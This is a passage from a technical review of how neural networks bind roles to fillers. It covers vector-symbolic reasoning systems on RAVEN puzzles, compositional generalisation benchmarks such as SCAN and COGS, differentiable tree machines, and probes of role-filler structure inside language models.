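To test the addition rule, the system binds the first two panels in each of the first two rows and measures how similar the result is to the third panel. The rule's score is the product of these two similarities and the result of a check that the sum in the last row stays within the allowed range. If addition scores higher than every other rule, the system binds the first two panels of the last row and looks up the result in its list of number vectors.

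The same operations work when a panel's contents are uncertain. Suppose the first panel has two shapes with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1, and the second panel certainly has three. If e² stands for e ∘ e, the first panel's vector is 0.9e² + 0.1e³. Binding it with e³ gives 0.9e⁵ + 0.1e⁶, which represents a total of five shapes with probability 0.9 and six with probability 0.1.

For the distribute-three rule, the system gives every value an unrelated random vector and binds the three panels of each row. The order of binding makes no difference, so rows with the same three values produce the same vector. This property is useful here, although it makes "agent of the object" ambiguous in nested sentences. To fill the blank, the system unbinds the two known panels of the last row from the vector for a complete row.

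This greatly reduces computation when an attribute has many values. A 3×3 grid allows 511 arrangements of shapes, and there are about 265 million ways to satisfy the distribute-three rule with them. Hersche and colleagues compared NVSA's reasoning with a complete search through such possibilities by a modified version of an earlier system, PrAE. With the true attributes as input, the search took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 puzzles with 3×3 grids and got 97.5% right. NVSA took 63 minutes and got 96.9% right. It was faster because binding two sums binds every pair of their terms at once. On 2×2 grids, which allow fewer arrangements, NVSA was slower, taking 12.6 minutes compared with 1.1 for the search.

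NVSA uses vectors for some rules, but it computes progression and arithmetic on position directly from the probabilities, because RAVEN defines these rules through operations on individual squares of the grid.

Hersche and colleagues also tested analogies that need no written rules. In each puzzle, the first panel relates to the second as the third relates to an unknown fourth. Binding the image network's outputs for the three known panels gives the vector for the fourth, just as Kanerva's method finds Mexico's equivalent of the dollar. The closest match to this vector was correct in all 6,000 puzzles with one object per panel. The image network had learned from labelled attributes, but the reasoning consisted only of two self-inverse bindings.

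### Rules, labels and accuracy

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that NVSA and several earlier systems solved starting from images. SCL is a deep network without a vector-symbolic architecture, and its scores come from Hersche and colleagues' own training runs.

| System | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| PrAE | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| SCL | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| NVSA, trained with answers and rule labels | 87.7 | 88.1 |
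| NVSA, trained with attribute labels | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| People | 84.4 | – |

NVSA scores about the same on both datasets because it cannot use the flaw in RAVEN's candidates. It works out what the missing panel should contain before it processes the candidates. This protection comes from the reasoning procedure, so a system without binding could have it too.

Hersche and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand, so training changes only the image network. Even without labels for each object's type, size, colour and position, the network learns from labels that name the correct rule for each attribute. Adding the object labels raises accuracy by 11 percentage points.

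Perception accounts for most of the remaining errors. On RAVEN puzzles with 3×3 grids, NVSA solved 96.9% when it received the true attributes, but 57.1% when it worked from images without attribute labels. It used the same binding operations and written rules in both tests.

A similar weakness appeared on a third dataset, PGM. A single image network usually learned one attribute and performed at chance on the others, so Hersche and colleagues trained four networks, each for two attributes. The complete system solved 68.3% of the puzzles. MRNet, a deep network, got the same score when they ran it, though its developers had reported 93.4%.

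Few experiments have tested the choice of binding operation. Hersche and colleagues tried phases in place of sparse segments, but checked only whether encoding and decoding preserved a set of probabilities. Phases worked for unrelated values but distorted the probabilities for numbers. The researchers suspect that the distortion comes from the step that rescales a sum of phases, which is part of bundling, not binding. Neither they nor the developers of the two successors described below report how many puzzles a system solves when only the binding operation changes.

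### Learning the rules

NVSA needs a programmer who already knows the rules. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, developed a system that learns them, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC). Every rule has the same form, in which ⊘ stands for unbinding:

(c₁ ∘ c₂ ∘ … ∘ c₆) ⊘ (c₇ ∘ c₈ ∘ … ∘ c₁₂)

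Since binding adds numbers and unbinding subtracts them, each rule is a sum of six terms minus a sum of six others. Each term is a weighted mixture of eight vectors: the two known panels in the current row, five panels from the other rows, and a neutral vector that represents zero. To learn addition, ARLC has to set two of the first six terms to the current row's two known panels and the other ten terms to zero. With five rules of 12 terms and eight weights per term, ARLC has only 480 adjustable weights.

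The system applies all its rules to the first two rows, where the third panel is known, and gives a rule more weight if its results match. Rules can tie. For example, if the colours are 4, 5, 9 in the first row, 7, 2, 9 in the second, and 3, 1 in the third, addition fits both complete rows. So does a simple version of distribute three, which checks only that the rows have the same total, here 18. In a true distribute-three puzzle, the columns have that total as well. The first column here adds up to 14, so a version of the rule that includes the column total gives the wrong colour for the known panels, which breaks the tie in favour of addition. An earlier version of the system allowed only six terms per rule, too few to include this check.

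ARLC learned from the correct contents of the third panels, without rule labels. It solved 92.4% of I-RAVEN puzzles after training on 2×2 grids alone, and the same percentage when Camposampiero and colleagues set its weights by hand. NVSA solved 88.1%, but it worked from images, while ARLC received the true attributes as input. Most of ARLC's errors were in layouts with grids. The template treats each arrangement of shapes as a single number, so it cannot express a rule such as "fill every square that is filled in either of the first two panels".

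One of the changes that improved ARLC removed some binding. The earlier version stored position and number in a single vector, each bound to its own learned key. This kept the two distinct but prevented the system from adding and subtracting their values. Storing them in separate vectors and training only on 2×2 grids together raised accuracy from 79.5% to 87.6%.

In *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem with positions. Their system, Rel-SAR, numbers the squares of a 3×3 grid with vectors that repeat after nine steps. Binding the vector for the whole grid with the vector for one step moves every shape to the next square, and shapes in the last square return to the first. Other vectors represent true and false for rules that combine the filled squares of two panels.

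Rel-SAR describes each numerical rule by a few powers. For three panels with vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, it computes

r = v₁ᵃ ∘ v₂ᵇ ∘ v₃ᶜ

where a negative power means unbinding. For addition, a and b are −1 and c is 1, so r represents v₃ − v₁ − v₂, which is zero in every row that follows the rule. A separate neural network examines the eight known panels and predicts the powers. If r comes out the same in each row, the system accepts the rule and solves for the missing panel.

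Rel-SAR solved 99.2% of I-RAVEN puzzles when given the true attributes, compared with ARLC's 92.4%. Nearly all the gain was in grid layouts, which is good evidence that the new position vectors work. Rel-SAR solved 98.0% when given images, about ten points more than NVSA. This comparison is harder to interpret because Rel-SAR also has a larger image network and vectors of 3,000 elements instead of 512. It also needed rule labels, but attribute labels barely changed its score.

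A system can score high on I-RAVEN without built-in binding. Sun and colleagues list DRNet, a deep network without a vector-symbolic architecture, at 97.6%. They also give SCL's published score as 95.0%, whereas Hersche and colleagues obtained 84.3% when they trained SCL themselves.

### Familiar rules on new attributes

A harder test leaves one combination of attribute and rule out of training. A system might train on puzzles in which size never follows a progression, though type and colour do, and then be tested only on puzzles in which size does.

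NVSA scored at least 99.9% on seven of the eleven combinations in this test and between 78% and 82% on the other four. Two deep networks, LEN and CoPINet, scored between 22% and 39%. But NVSA's written rules already cover every attribute, so the test could only show whether its image network had learned the attribute values well enough.

The test is more informative for systems that learn their rules. On one-object puzzles with the true attributes as input, ARLC scored between 98.6% and 100% on all eleven combinations, while an ordinary network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%. ARLC is designed to apply a single set of rules to all attributes and to represent size 3 and colour 3 by the same vector, so a progression it has learned for type works for size without further training.

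Rel-SAR also uses common number vectors, but its scores varied more. It scored at least 97.9% on every rule for type and size. For colour, it scored 96.8% on constant, 89.5% on progression, 86.4% on arithmetic and 70.7% on distribute three. Colour has ten values, while type has five and size has six. Sun and colleagues suspect that the network that predicts the powers does not generalise to values outside the range it has seen. ARLC has no such network. It tries all its rules and keeps those that fit. Both systems can add any two numbers by binding, so their scores most likely differ because of how they select a rule.

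### Language models on the same puzzles

Language models can attempt these puzzles if someone writes out the attributes as numbers. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B this way on 500 I-RAVEN puzzles with one object per panel. The models did best when each attribute had its own prompt and the answer was decided by majority vote over seven attempts. GPT-4 then solved 93.2% of the puzzles and Llama-3 85.0%, compared with 98.4% for ARLC. Most of the models' errors came from the arithmetic rule, and both models nearly always found the right value for the other three rules.

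The researchers then lengthened the rows to ten panels and increased the range of values. In an arithmetic row, the last value might now be the sum of the first nine. The table shows how often each system found the right value for attributes that followed an arithmetic rule.

| System | Three panels, up to 10 values | Ten panels, 50 values | Ten panels, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 45.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
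| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| ARLC, learned rules | 99.9% | 81.6% | 61.6% |
| ARLC, hand-set rules | 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

ARLC needed more terms per rule for the longer rows. A wider range of values required only a longer list of number vectors, without retraining, because repeated binding defines a vector for every whole number. ARLC uses the same vectors and the same binding whether its rules are learned or set by hand. The gap between 61.6% and 99.5% must therefore come from the learned rules, since exact addition is of limited use if a rule adds the wrong terms.

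Solving a whole puzzle was easier than these figures suggest. With ten panels and 1,000 values, GPT-4 still picked the right candidate 76.6% of the time, and ARLC with learned rules 90.6%. Even when a system gets a sum wrong, the other attributes often rule out enough candidates for it to choose correctly.

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On the hardest version of the longer puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini found 60.8% of the arithmetic values and DeepSeek R1 found 65.8%. Both models received all the attributes of a puzzle in one prompt, whereas GPT-4, which scored 8.4%, had received 21 prompts per puzzle.

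The researchers then simulated imperfect vision by adding irrelevant attributes with random values and replacing each definite value with a probability distribution. For example, a colour of 40 might become 40 with probability 0.7, 39 with probability 0.2 and 41 with probability 0.1. Accuracy on whole puzzles fell from 86.6% on the original I-RAVEN to 17.0% for o3-mini, from 80.6% to 23.2% for R1, and from 98.6% to 88.0% for ARLC.

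Two features of ARLC help here. It represents uncertain values directly as weighted sums of number vectors, as NVSA does, while the language models had to work through the probabilities as text. The researchers also added a formula, which doesn't involve vectors, that gives less weight to attributes that no rule fits well. It divides each attribute's contribution by the entropy of the system's confidence in its five rules, which measures how evenly that confidence is spread. If one rule has 96% of the confidence and the others have 1% each, the attribute counts about seven times as much as one for which all five rules are equally likely. This weighting is very well suited to handling random attributes, and it would work in a system without binding.

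More capable models have since replaced all four language models, so these scores from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The comparison also favoured ARLC in one respect, because it had trained on puzzles of this kind and could express only rules built from addition and subtraction, while the language models had to find the type of rule themselves. In early trials, the reasoning models sometimes found valid patterns that were not among the four rules, such as relations between the binary forms of the numbers.

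### New combinations in images

All the tests of ARLC started from correct attributes, but a solution to the binding problem also has to recognise familiar features in new combinations, starting from pixels. Hersche and colleagues tested this with panels containing one object in a 2×2 grid. In one version, every training object was in one of two chosen positions or had one of two chosen types, while the test objects had none of these positions or types. Each position and type therefore appeared in training, but the test combinations did not. Other versions did the same with the remaining pairs of attributes.

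NVSA's image network scored 0% on all six pairs because training lowers the score of every combination that appears only in the test. For each training image, the network learns to raise the score of the correct object and lower the scores of all the others in the list of object vectors. Each object vector is almost at right angles to all the others, even those that share three of its four attributes, so the product of attribute vectors behaves here like a conjunctive code with 6,600 separate units.

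Hersche and colleagues then represented an object as a sum of role-filler pairs, such as (colour role ∘ red) + (type role ∘ square), so that objects with shared features have similar vectors. They also gave neighbouring colours and neighbouring sizes similar vectors. Accuracy rose for four of the six pairs, but because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped.

Sun and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of binding from the effect of how values are encoded. Rel-SAR stores an object's type, size and colour as a sum of role-filler pairs. It still scored 0% on all of the six pairs tested when the values had random vectors, but improved on all six when neighbouring values had similar vectors.

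| Attributes in new combinations | Random vectors, either system | NVSA, sum of pairs and similar vectors | Rel-SAR, similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 0% | 72.0% | 89.5% |
| Colour and size | 0% | 29.3% | 82.6% |
| Position and colour | 0% | 34.8% | 73.5% |
| Position and size | 0% | 15.1% | 31.4% |
| Position and type | 0% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Size and type | 0% | 0% | 13.9% |

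Similar vectors probably help because an unfamiliar colour then lies between familiar ones, so a network can interpolate. Interpolation does not explain everything, because colour and type gave the best results even though types have no natural order. It is also little help with items such as names or nouns, which usually have no neighbours to interpolate between.

New combinations of whole objects were much easier. After training on 2×2 grids with one or two objects, NVSA correctly read 97.3% of panels with three or four objects, and Rel-SAR read all of them correctly. Bundling explains much of this, because the vector for a fuller panel is a sum of object vectors that the network can already produce. But the network has to learn to add them. After training on panels with at most one object, NVSA correctly read 92.4% of panels with two objects, while Rel-SAR correctly read only 0.3%, because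 it had learned that every panel contains exactly one object.

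## Language and symbol-manipulation tests on unseen combinations

Language is a stricter test of compositional generalisation than colour or size, because a network usually cannot interpolate to a new verb or name. To build a test, a researcher removes every example of a chosen combination from the training data, keeps examples of its parts, and tests the trained network on the combination.

The difficulty of a test on unseen combinations depends on what the training data contains. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) grades tests by three levels of systematicity that Hadley defined in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences in which every word is in a grammatical position it had in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle words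 in positions they never had in training, including inside embedded clauses.

### "Jump" and "hedgehog"

Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It is a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time.

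Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. Vegner and colleagues think this split probably requires only weak systematicity.

The "jump" split is much harder. Training includes the one-word command "jump" and every command with the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The test consists of longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". Out of 180 network designs, the best scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in training as part of commands such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action occurs only with the single word "jump". The network's internal vector for "jump" was also unlike those for other commands. The closest had a cosine of only 0.15 with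 it, compared with 0.73 between "run" and "look". Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

In the length split, the training commands take up to 22 actions and the test commands take 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, so some of its errors came from stopping too early.

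Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test with a wider range of English grammar. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical form. Leaving out a mark for "the", the sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

hedgehog(x₁), cake(x₄), eat.agent(x₂, x₁), eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

where the subscripts are word positions, counted from zero, and the "theme" is the thing eaten. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. In the test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog", so the correct answer includes hedgehog(x₄) and like.theme(x₂, x₄). This tests whether a filler keeps its meaning in a new role.

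COGS has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 test sentences each. Kim and Linzen tested the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. All three scored between 96% and 99% on sentences like those in training. On the new combinations, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. Nearly all the correct answers involved a familiar sentence structure with a word in a new place. When the structure was new, accuracy was close to zero. For instance, the networks had seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" as objects but could not interpret them as subjects.

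Part of this failure came from the notation. Vegner and colleagues describe a revised version, ReCOGS, that removes irrelevant symbols and changes the numbering of variables in the logical forms without changing their meanings. The same kinds of network do much better on new structures in this version.

### A machine that moves subtrees

Some of the first systems with explicit binding to be tested this way answered questions about short stories. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, trained a recurrent network to break sentences into parts and bind them with tensor products. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, it had the best results at the time and generalised more systematically than other methods. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) made the test harder by swapping words between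 the 20 tasks. Tensor-product networks scored higher with an added component that helped them split their input into roles and fillers, which suggests that finding the parts was harder than binding them.

Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, avoided that difficulty by giving their system ready-made trees. In their Differentiable Tree Machine, every position in a binary tree has its own role vector, at right angles to all the others, and a tensor product binds each word to its position. The machine's three operations are extracting the left subtree, extracting the right subtree, and joining two trees under a new root. Each extraction is a fixed matrix that moves everything in the subtree up one level, whatever the words are.

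A Transformer chooses which operation to apply at each step and which earlier trees to apply it to. During training it uses weighted mixtures of operations and trees, so that small adjustments to the weights can improve the result. By the end of training, almost all the weight is on one choice. When limited to single choices from the start, the machine failed to learn even the training examples in most runs.

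In the main tasks, systems convert active or passive sentences into logical form or back. One test uses adjectives that never occur in training, and another uses longer strings of adjectives, which fill new positions in the tree. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs for converting between active sentences and logical form. Every system in the table scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of sentence.

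| System | New adjectives | New structures |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0% | 0% |
| Tree Transformer | 0% | 3% |
| Tree-to-tree LSTM | 0% | 10% |
| Differentiable Tree Machine | 100% | 100% |
| The same machine with learned operations | 99% | 35% |

The last row separates the effect of binding from the effect of the three operations. If the machine has to learn its operations, it can still handle new adjectives, because the operations act only on positions, not words. But it no longer reliably handles new structures. Binding therefore explains the success with new words, while success with new structures depends on operations that the designers wrote.

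The other systems' scores of zero on new adjectives are weaker evidence for binding than they seem. To produce an adjective, an ordinary network usually has to activate an output unit for that word, and if the word never appears in training, the network never learns to activate its unit. The tree machine only has to move the adjective's vector. A network with a mechanism for copying words from its input might do as well. Lake and Baroni had already warned that such mechanisms could solve SCAN without helping on more general problems. The gap was also smaller on a fourth task, which requires only finding the right part of a tree. The tree machine scored 94% on new adjectives and 93% on new structures, while the others scored 66% on new adjectives and between 47% and 74% on new structures.

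Besides the trees and the operations, the designers supplied a maximum depth and a single vocabulary for input and output, and they fixed the number of steps in advance, at between 12 and 28 according to *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024). The Transformer still had to learn the procedure, and in one case it learned one that the researchers had not expected. To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, the machine must add the words "was" and "by", but none of the three operations inserts a word by itself. The machine learned to extract a missing subtree, which gives an empty tree, and then to join two empty trees under the new word.

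### SCAN with supplied trees

*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) made the machine smaller and adapted it to ordinary sequences of words. The sparse version stores a tree as a list of word vectors, each with a position number. The root is 1, its left child is 2 and its right child is 3. To extract the left subtree, the machine keeps the even positions and halves them, so position 2 becomes the new root. To join two trees, it doubles every position in both, adds 1 to those from the right tree, and puts a new root at position 1.

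This is mathematically a tensor product in which each role has a single active unit. No two positions share any units, so there is no crosstalk, but the result is closer to a conventional data structure than to a vector-symbolic architecture (VSA). It also loses one of the original attractions of tensor products, which was that similar positions could have similar role vectors.

The next table gives the percentage of SCAN commands that each system got right. The "new word" test omits "jump" from training altogether and uses the same words for input and output, so that a system could in principle copy the word. The "new template" test withholds an abstract pattern of words. The "new mixtures" test keeps the frequencies of individual words the same in the training and test sets but makes the sequences as different as possible. NQG uses a neural network to learn a grammar. The first three rows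 show the best of five runs.

| System | Familiar | "Jump" split | New word | Longer outputs | New template | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 2 |
| NQG | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sparse tree machine, best run | 100 | 99 | 99 | 75 | 95 | 3 |
| Sparse tree machine, average | 80 | 51 | 80 | 34 | 19 | 2 |

The averages appear only in an appendix. The best run nearly solved the "jump" split, but the average was 51%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Some runs never learned even the training set. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection predicts this unevenness for networks that have to learn how to combine words. The binding was exact in every run, but the Transformer's success in learning which operations to choose varied.

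The best run's score on longer outputs also depended on supplied structure. For the results in the table, the machine trained on output trees from a parser that the researchers wrote for SCAN. When they replaced these with trees of a uniform shape, the best score fell from 75% to 6%. The machine could handle the new word only if the word vectors were random and training did not update them. With the uniform trees, the best score on the "jump" split was 87% if the researchers added random noise to the vectors during training and 0% if they did not.

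NQG solved three of the difficult splits without binding any vectors, so a high score on SCAN does not by itself show that a model binds vectors. However, NQG failed two splits that the tree machine nearly solved in its best run.

Results outside SCAN were mixed. One test required translating small programs from one programming language to another. The training programs used only the variable names x and y, and the test programs introduced z. The sparse tree machine averaged 43%, with a best run of 61%, compared with 3% for the best Transformer. The Transformer did better on GeoQuery, a dataset for turning English questions into database queries that has only about 500 training examples. It scored 88% on familiar kinds of question and 79% on new templates, while the tree machine's best runs scored 73% and 20%.

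All these systems use tensor products or an equivalent. Researchers have hardly tested VSAs with fixed-length vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, on SCAN or COGS. Pence and colleagues say the standard way to evaluate a new design is to store and retrieve random vectors. They also trained networks with several kinds of binding, but on labelling tasks that don't require assembling sentences.

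Capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. SCAN's longest answers have 48 actions, each chosen from six options. A vector of about 1,800 elements could hold such a sequence with a 99% chance of reading every action correctly, according to the formula of Frady and colleagues. A VSA for SCAN would still need a component to choose the operations, which was the unreliable part of the tree machine.

Newer work on tensor products has not filled this gap. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built binding and unbinding into attention, the step in which a Transformer selects information from other parts of its input. They trained one layer to copy an attribute from one object to another, with no red squares in the training data. The layer had a lower error on red squares than an ordinary attention layer, even when they added a component that mixed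 colour with shape. But they supplied the attributes by hand, did not stack layers as a Transformer does, and did not test language.

### Fillers that never occurred in training

If a role is a true variable, it should accept a filler the system has never encountered. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*. Their networks read a short generated story about a visit to a coffee shop, followed by a query for a role. In one story, Alice sits with Bob and Chris performs a poem, so the answer to the query "poet" is Chris. Most fillers can occur at different points in different stories, so the network can't answer just by memorising positions. Every word is a random vector of 50 numbers, so the vector doesn't indicate whether the word is a name or a drink.

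Chen and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and two networks with an additional memory. One of the memory networks stores information by adding tensor products of its own activity to a rapidly changing matrix, and the other writes to a separate list of memory slots.

After training with only six possible fillers for each role, all four networks could answer queries about new stories that used the same fillers. When the test stories had new fillers, all four scored 0%, below the 2.3% expected from guessing, because they always answered with a filler from training. The networks had learned to choose among particular words, much as a network with a conjunctive code would.

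The researchers then gave every story newly generated filler vectors, in both training and testing. The two networks with additional memory learned to answer all six kinds of query about fillers they had never encountered. The LSTM learned only the query about the story's subject, who always appears in the same place, and the simple recurrent network learned none. The stories had no labels for roles or fillers. The networks learned to treat roles as variables when training made memorising fillers useless and they had additional memory to store the fillers. Chen and colleagues caution that a larger LSTM might succeed without the additional memory.

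In another experiment, the researchers kept each of 1,000 fillers out of one of four roles during training and tested it only in that role. Both networks with additional memory scored 100%. But none of the networks consistently succeeded when the end of the story was moved to the beginning. The networks had learned to bind any filler, but they still relied on the story's usual order to work out which role it had.

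A VSA could bind a new name to a role and read it back without training, provided its clean-up memory contained the name's vector. Chen and colleagues' scoring met the same condition, because it compared each answer with a list that included the new fillers. But a VSA would still have to work out from the story that Chris is the poet.

### Networks that learn to combine

Generating new fillers for every story is a simple form of meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Lake and Baroni suggested meta-learning in 2018 as a way to solve SCAN. In one training episode, "jump" might mean walk, and in the next, look. The network gets a few examples with each command. Since no word has a fixed meaning across episodes, the network can only succeed by inferring the meanings from the examples and combining them.

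In 2023, the same two researchers trained a standard Transformer in this way, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. The trained model solved the "jump" split almost perfectly and did nearly as well on familiar words in new roles in COGS, without any built-in binding operation. It still failed on SCAN's longer outputs and on new sentence structures in COGS. The original Differentiable Tree Machine had handled new structures on its own tasks, but its designers had written the tree operations for it.

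Russin and colleagues review evidence that pretraining on large amounts of text can work as a kind of meta-learning, even though large language models do not train on specially designed episodes. This is plausibly because documents often introduce a new name or term and then use it in several ways, so a model that can do the same predicts the text better. Current models routinely use newly invented function names throughout a long program, which requires putting an unfamiliar filler into many roles. The low scores from 2018 and 2020 came from small networks trained only on SCAN or COGS, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

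Small networks can still fail badly. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested a network that produces the weights of another network, using puzzles on a single row of coloured cells. Training included individual transformations, such as mirroring a pattern or filling it in, and the test combined them in pairs that training had left out. The better of two versions got 75.5% of the cells right but only 1% of the complete answers. A network can get most of a row right even when it fails to combine the transformations, so scores for individual cells or words can greatly overstate success.

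It is much harder to tell how far large language models go beyond their training data. The COGS experiment depends on "hedgehog" never being an object in training, but web training data certainly includes sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog. Researchers can solve part of this problem by inventing words, but they cannot invent new English grammar in the same way, or easily show that a sentence structure was absent from trillions of words. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training data researchers control.

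### Correct answers and reusable parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, whereas SCAN and COGS measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues distinguish representational systematicity, where a system's internal states are built from parts that it can reuse in other combinations, from behavioural systematicity, where the system gives correct answers on new combinations. They argue that researchers often take one as proof of the other.

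Correct answers can come from a shortcut. Vegner and colleagues cite work showing that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN. They also describe a similar problem in animal research, with a task meant to test whether animals understand "same" and "different". Some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items in a display were, without comparing them.

A network can also have reusable parts and still give wrong answers. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues review, researchers could read the variables behind a task from a Transformer's activity, but the Transformer failed when those variables appeared in new combinations. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the variables directly.

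The sparse tree machine is an even clearer case, because its designers built in the reusable parts. The same word vector can occupy any position in a tree, and the operations treat all words alike. Yet its best run scored only 3% on SCAN's new mixtures. Vegner and colleagues warn that one unsystematic component can prevent a system from behaving systematically. The Transformer that chooses the tree machine's operations is probably such a component.

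Built-in binding is therefore not sufficient for handling new combinations. The networks with additional memory and the meta-trained Transformer show that it is not necessary either, at least when a new or familiar word has to fill a new role. Those networks may have developed their own binding operation during training. Their scores cannot show whether they did, because a network with reusable parts and one with a good enough shortcut would give the same answers. Researchers have to change the network's internal activity directly to tell the two apart, as in the proposed test that replaces Jack with Bill.

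## How trained language models bind without built-in algebra

A language model has no built-in binding operation, yet it can tell "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". To find out how, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside trained networks with the output of a formula built from roles and fillers, then checked whether the networks still worked.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

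The simplest networks they studied have two halves. An encoder turns a list of letters into a single vector, and a decoder uses only that vector to produce an output, such as the same list in reverse. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order. McCoy and colleagues approximate it as

E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the filler vector for a letter and rᵢ is the role vector for its position. The formula adds the tensor products of all the pairs into one table. The matrix W then turns this table into a vector of the network's own length, and b is a constant. A training procedure adjusts f, r, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's, while the network itself stays fixed.

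The researchers give the formula's vector to the original decoder and count how often the entire output is correct, because the decoder might depend on small details that the formula misses, even when the numerical match is close.

They also had to guess the roles. A letter's role could be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, or the letters on either side of it. As a control, they gave every letter the same role, which recorded the letters but not their order.

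In each of ten recurrent networks that reverse lists, roles that combine a letter's position from the left with its position from the right gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time. Roles that use only the position from the right did nearly as well, and roles that use only the position from the left did poorly. This is plausible because reversing a list puts its last letter first.

If roles are positions counted from the left, the formula requires that the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS equal the vector for VMZ, because the terms for Q and S cancel. Nothing in a recurrent network's design forces its vectors to obey this rule, so such success is not guaranteed.

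The researchers repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With the combined positions as roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve cases and 97.3% in the other. The scheme based on neighbouring letters did worse in every case despite having 729 roles, compared with 21 for combined positions, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the high accuracy.

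Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied the same idea to SCAN in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, analysing a recurrent network that got 98.47% of test commands right. Their best handwritten role scheme preserved only 44.00% of the correct outputs, while roles learned by a second network preserved 94.83%. Some of the learned roles were easy to interpret: one occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands that contained "after", so together they indicated which half of a command to carry out first. However, the study used SCAN's random split, which does not test "jump" in new commands. The method also gave no evidence of compositional structure in four networks that encode ordinary English sentences.

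### From letters to language models

A language model produces a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it has no obvious single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop's vector, because a model that reads from left to right has processed the whole sentence by that point. For each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector. Counting only word-for-word matches, the networks reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually more than 85% of word lists and more than half of more complicated sentences.

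The formula's vectors worked perfectly for simple sentences and about as well as the real vectors for lists. For complicated sentences, they worked better than the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the real vectors and 96% with the formula's. The researchers conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the role-filler structure, and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula computes its vector from the correct words in the correct roles, so it can also restore details that the language model's own vector had lost, much as a clean-up memory does.

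These tests could not show whether the language model itself uses the structure, because a newly trained network read the vectors. The researchers next replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with the formula's at every layer, for all the input tokens that varied between examples. Working from these replacements, GPT-OSS did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

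The most successful version assumed that each token's vector also contains all the earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in a role that combines the subject-noun and object-noun positions. With vectors built from these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. Versions with only one role-filler pair per token did worse, so the tokens' vectors probably contain information about other tokens.

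The formula replaces only part of what GPT-OSS does. The researchers wrote the program that assigns the roles, such as "adjective modifying the object", so the fit does not explain how GPT-OSS works out which word has which role. The formula also does not do the arithmetic. For 7 + −6 × 3, it adds a separate contribution from each number, and GPT-OSS still has to multiply and add as it writes the answer.

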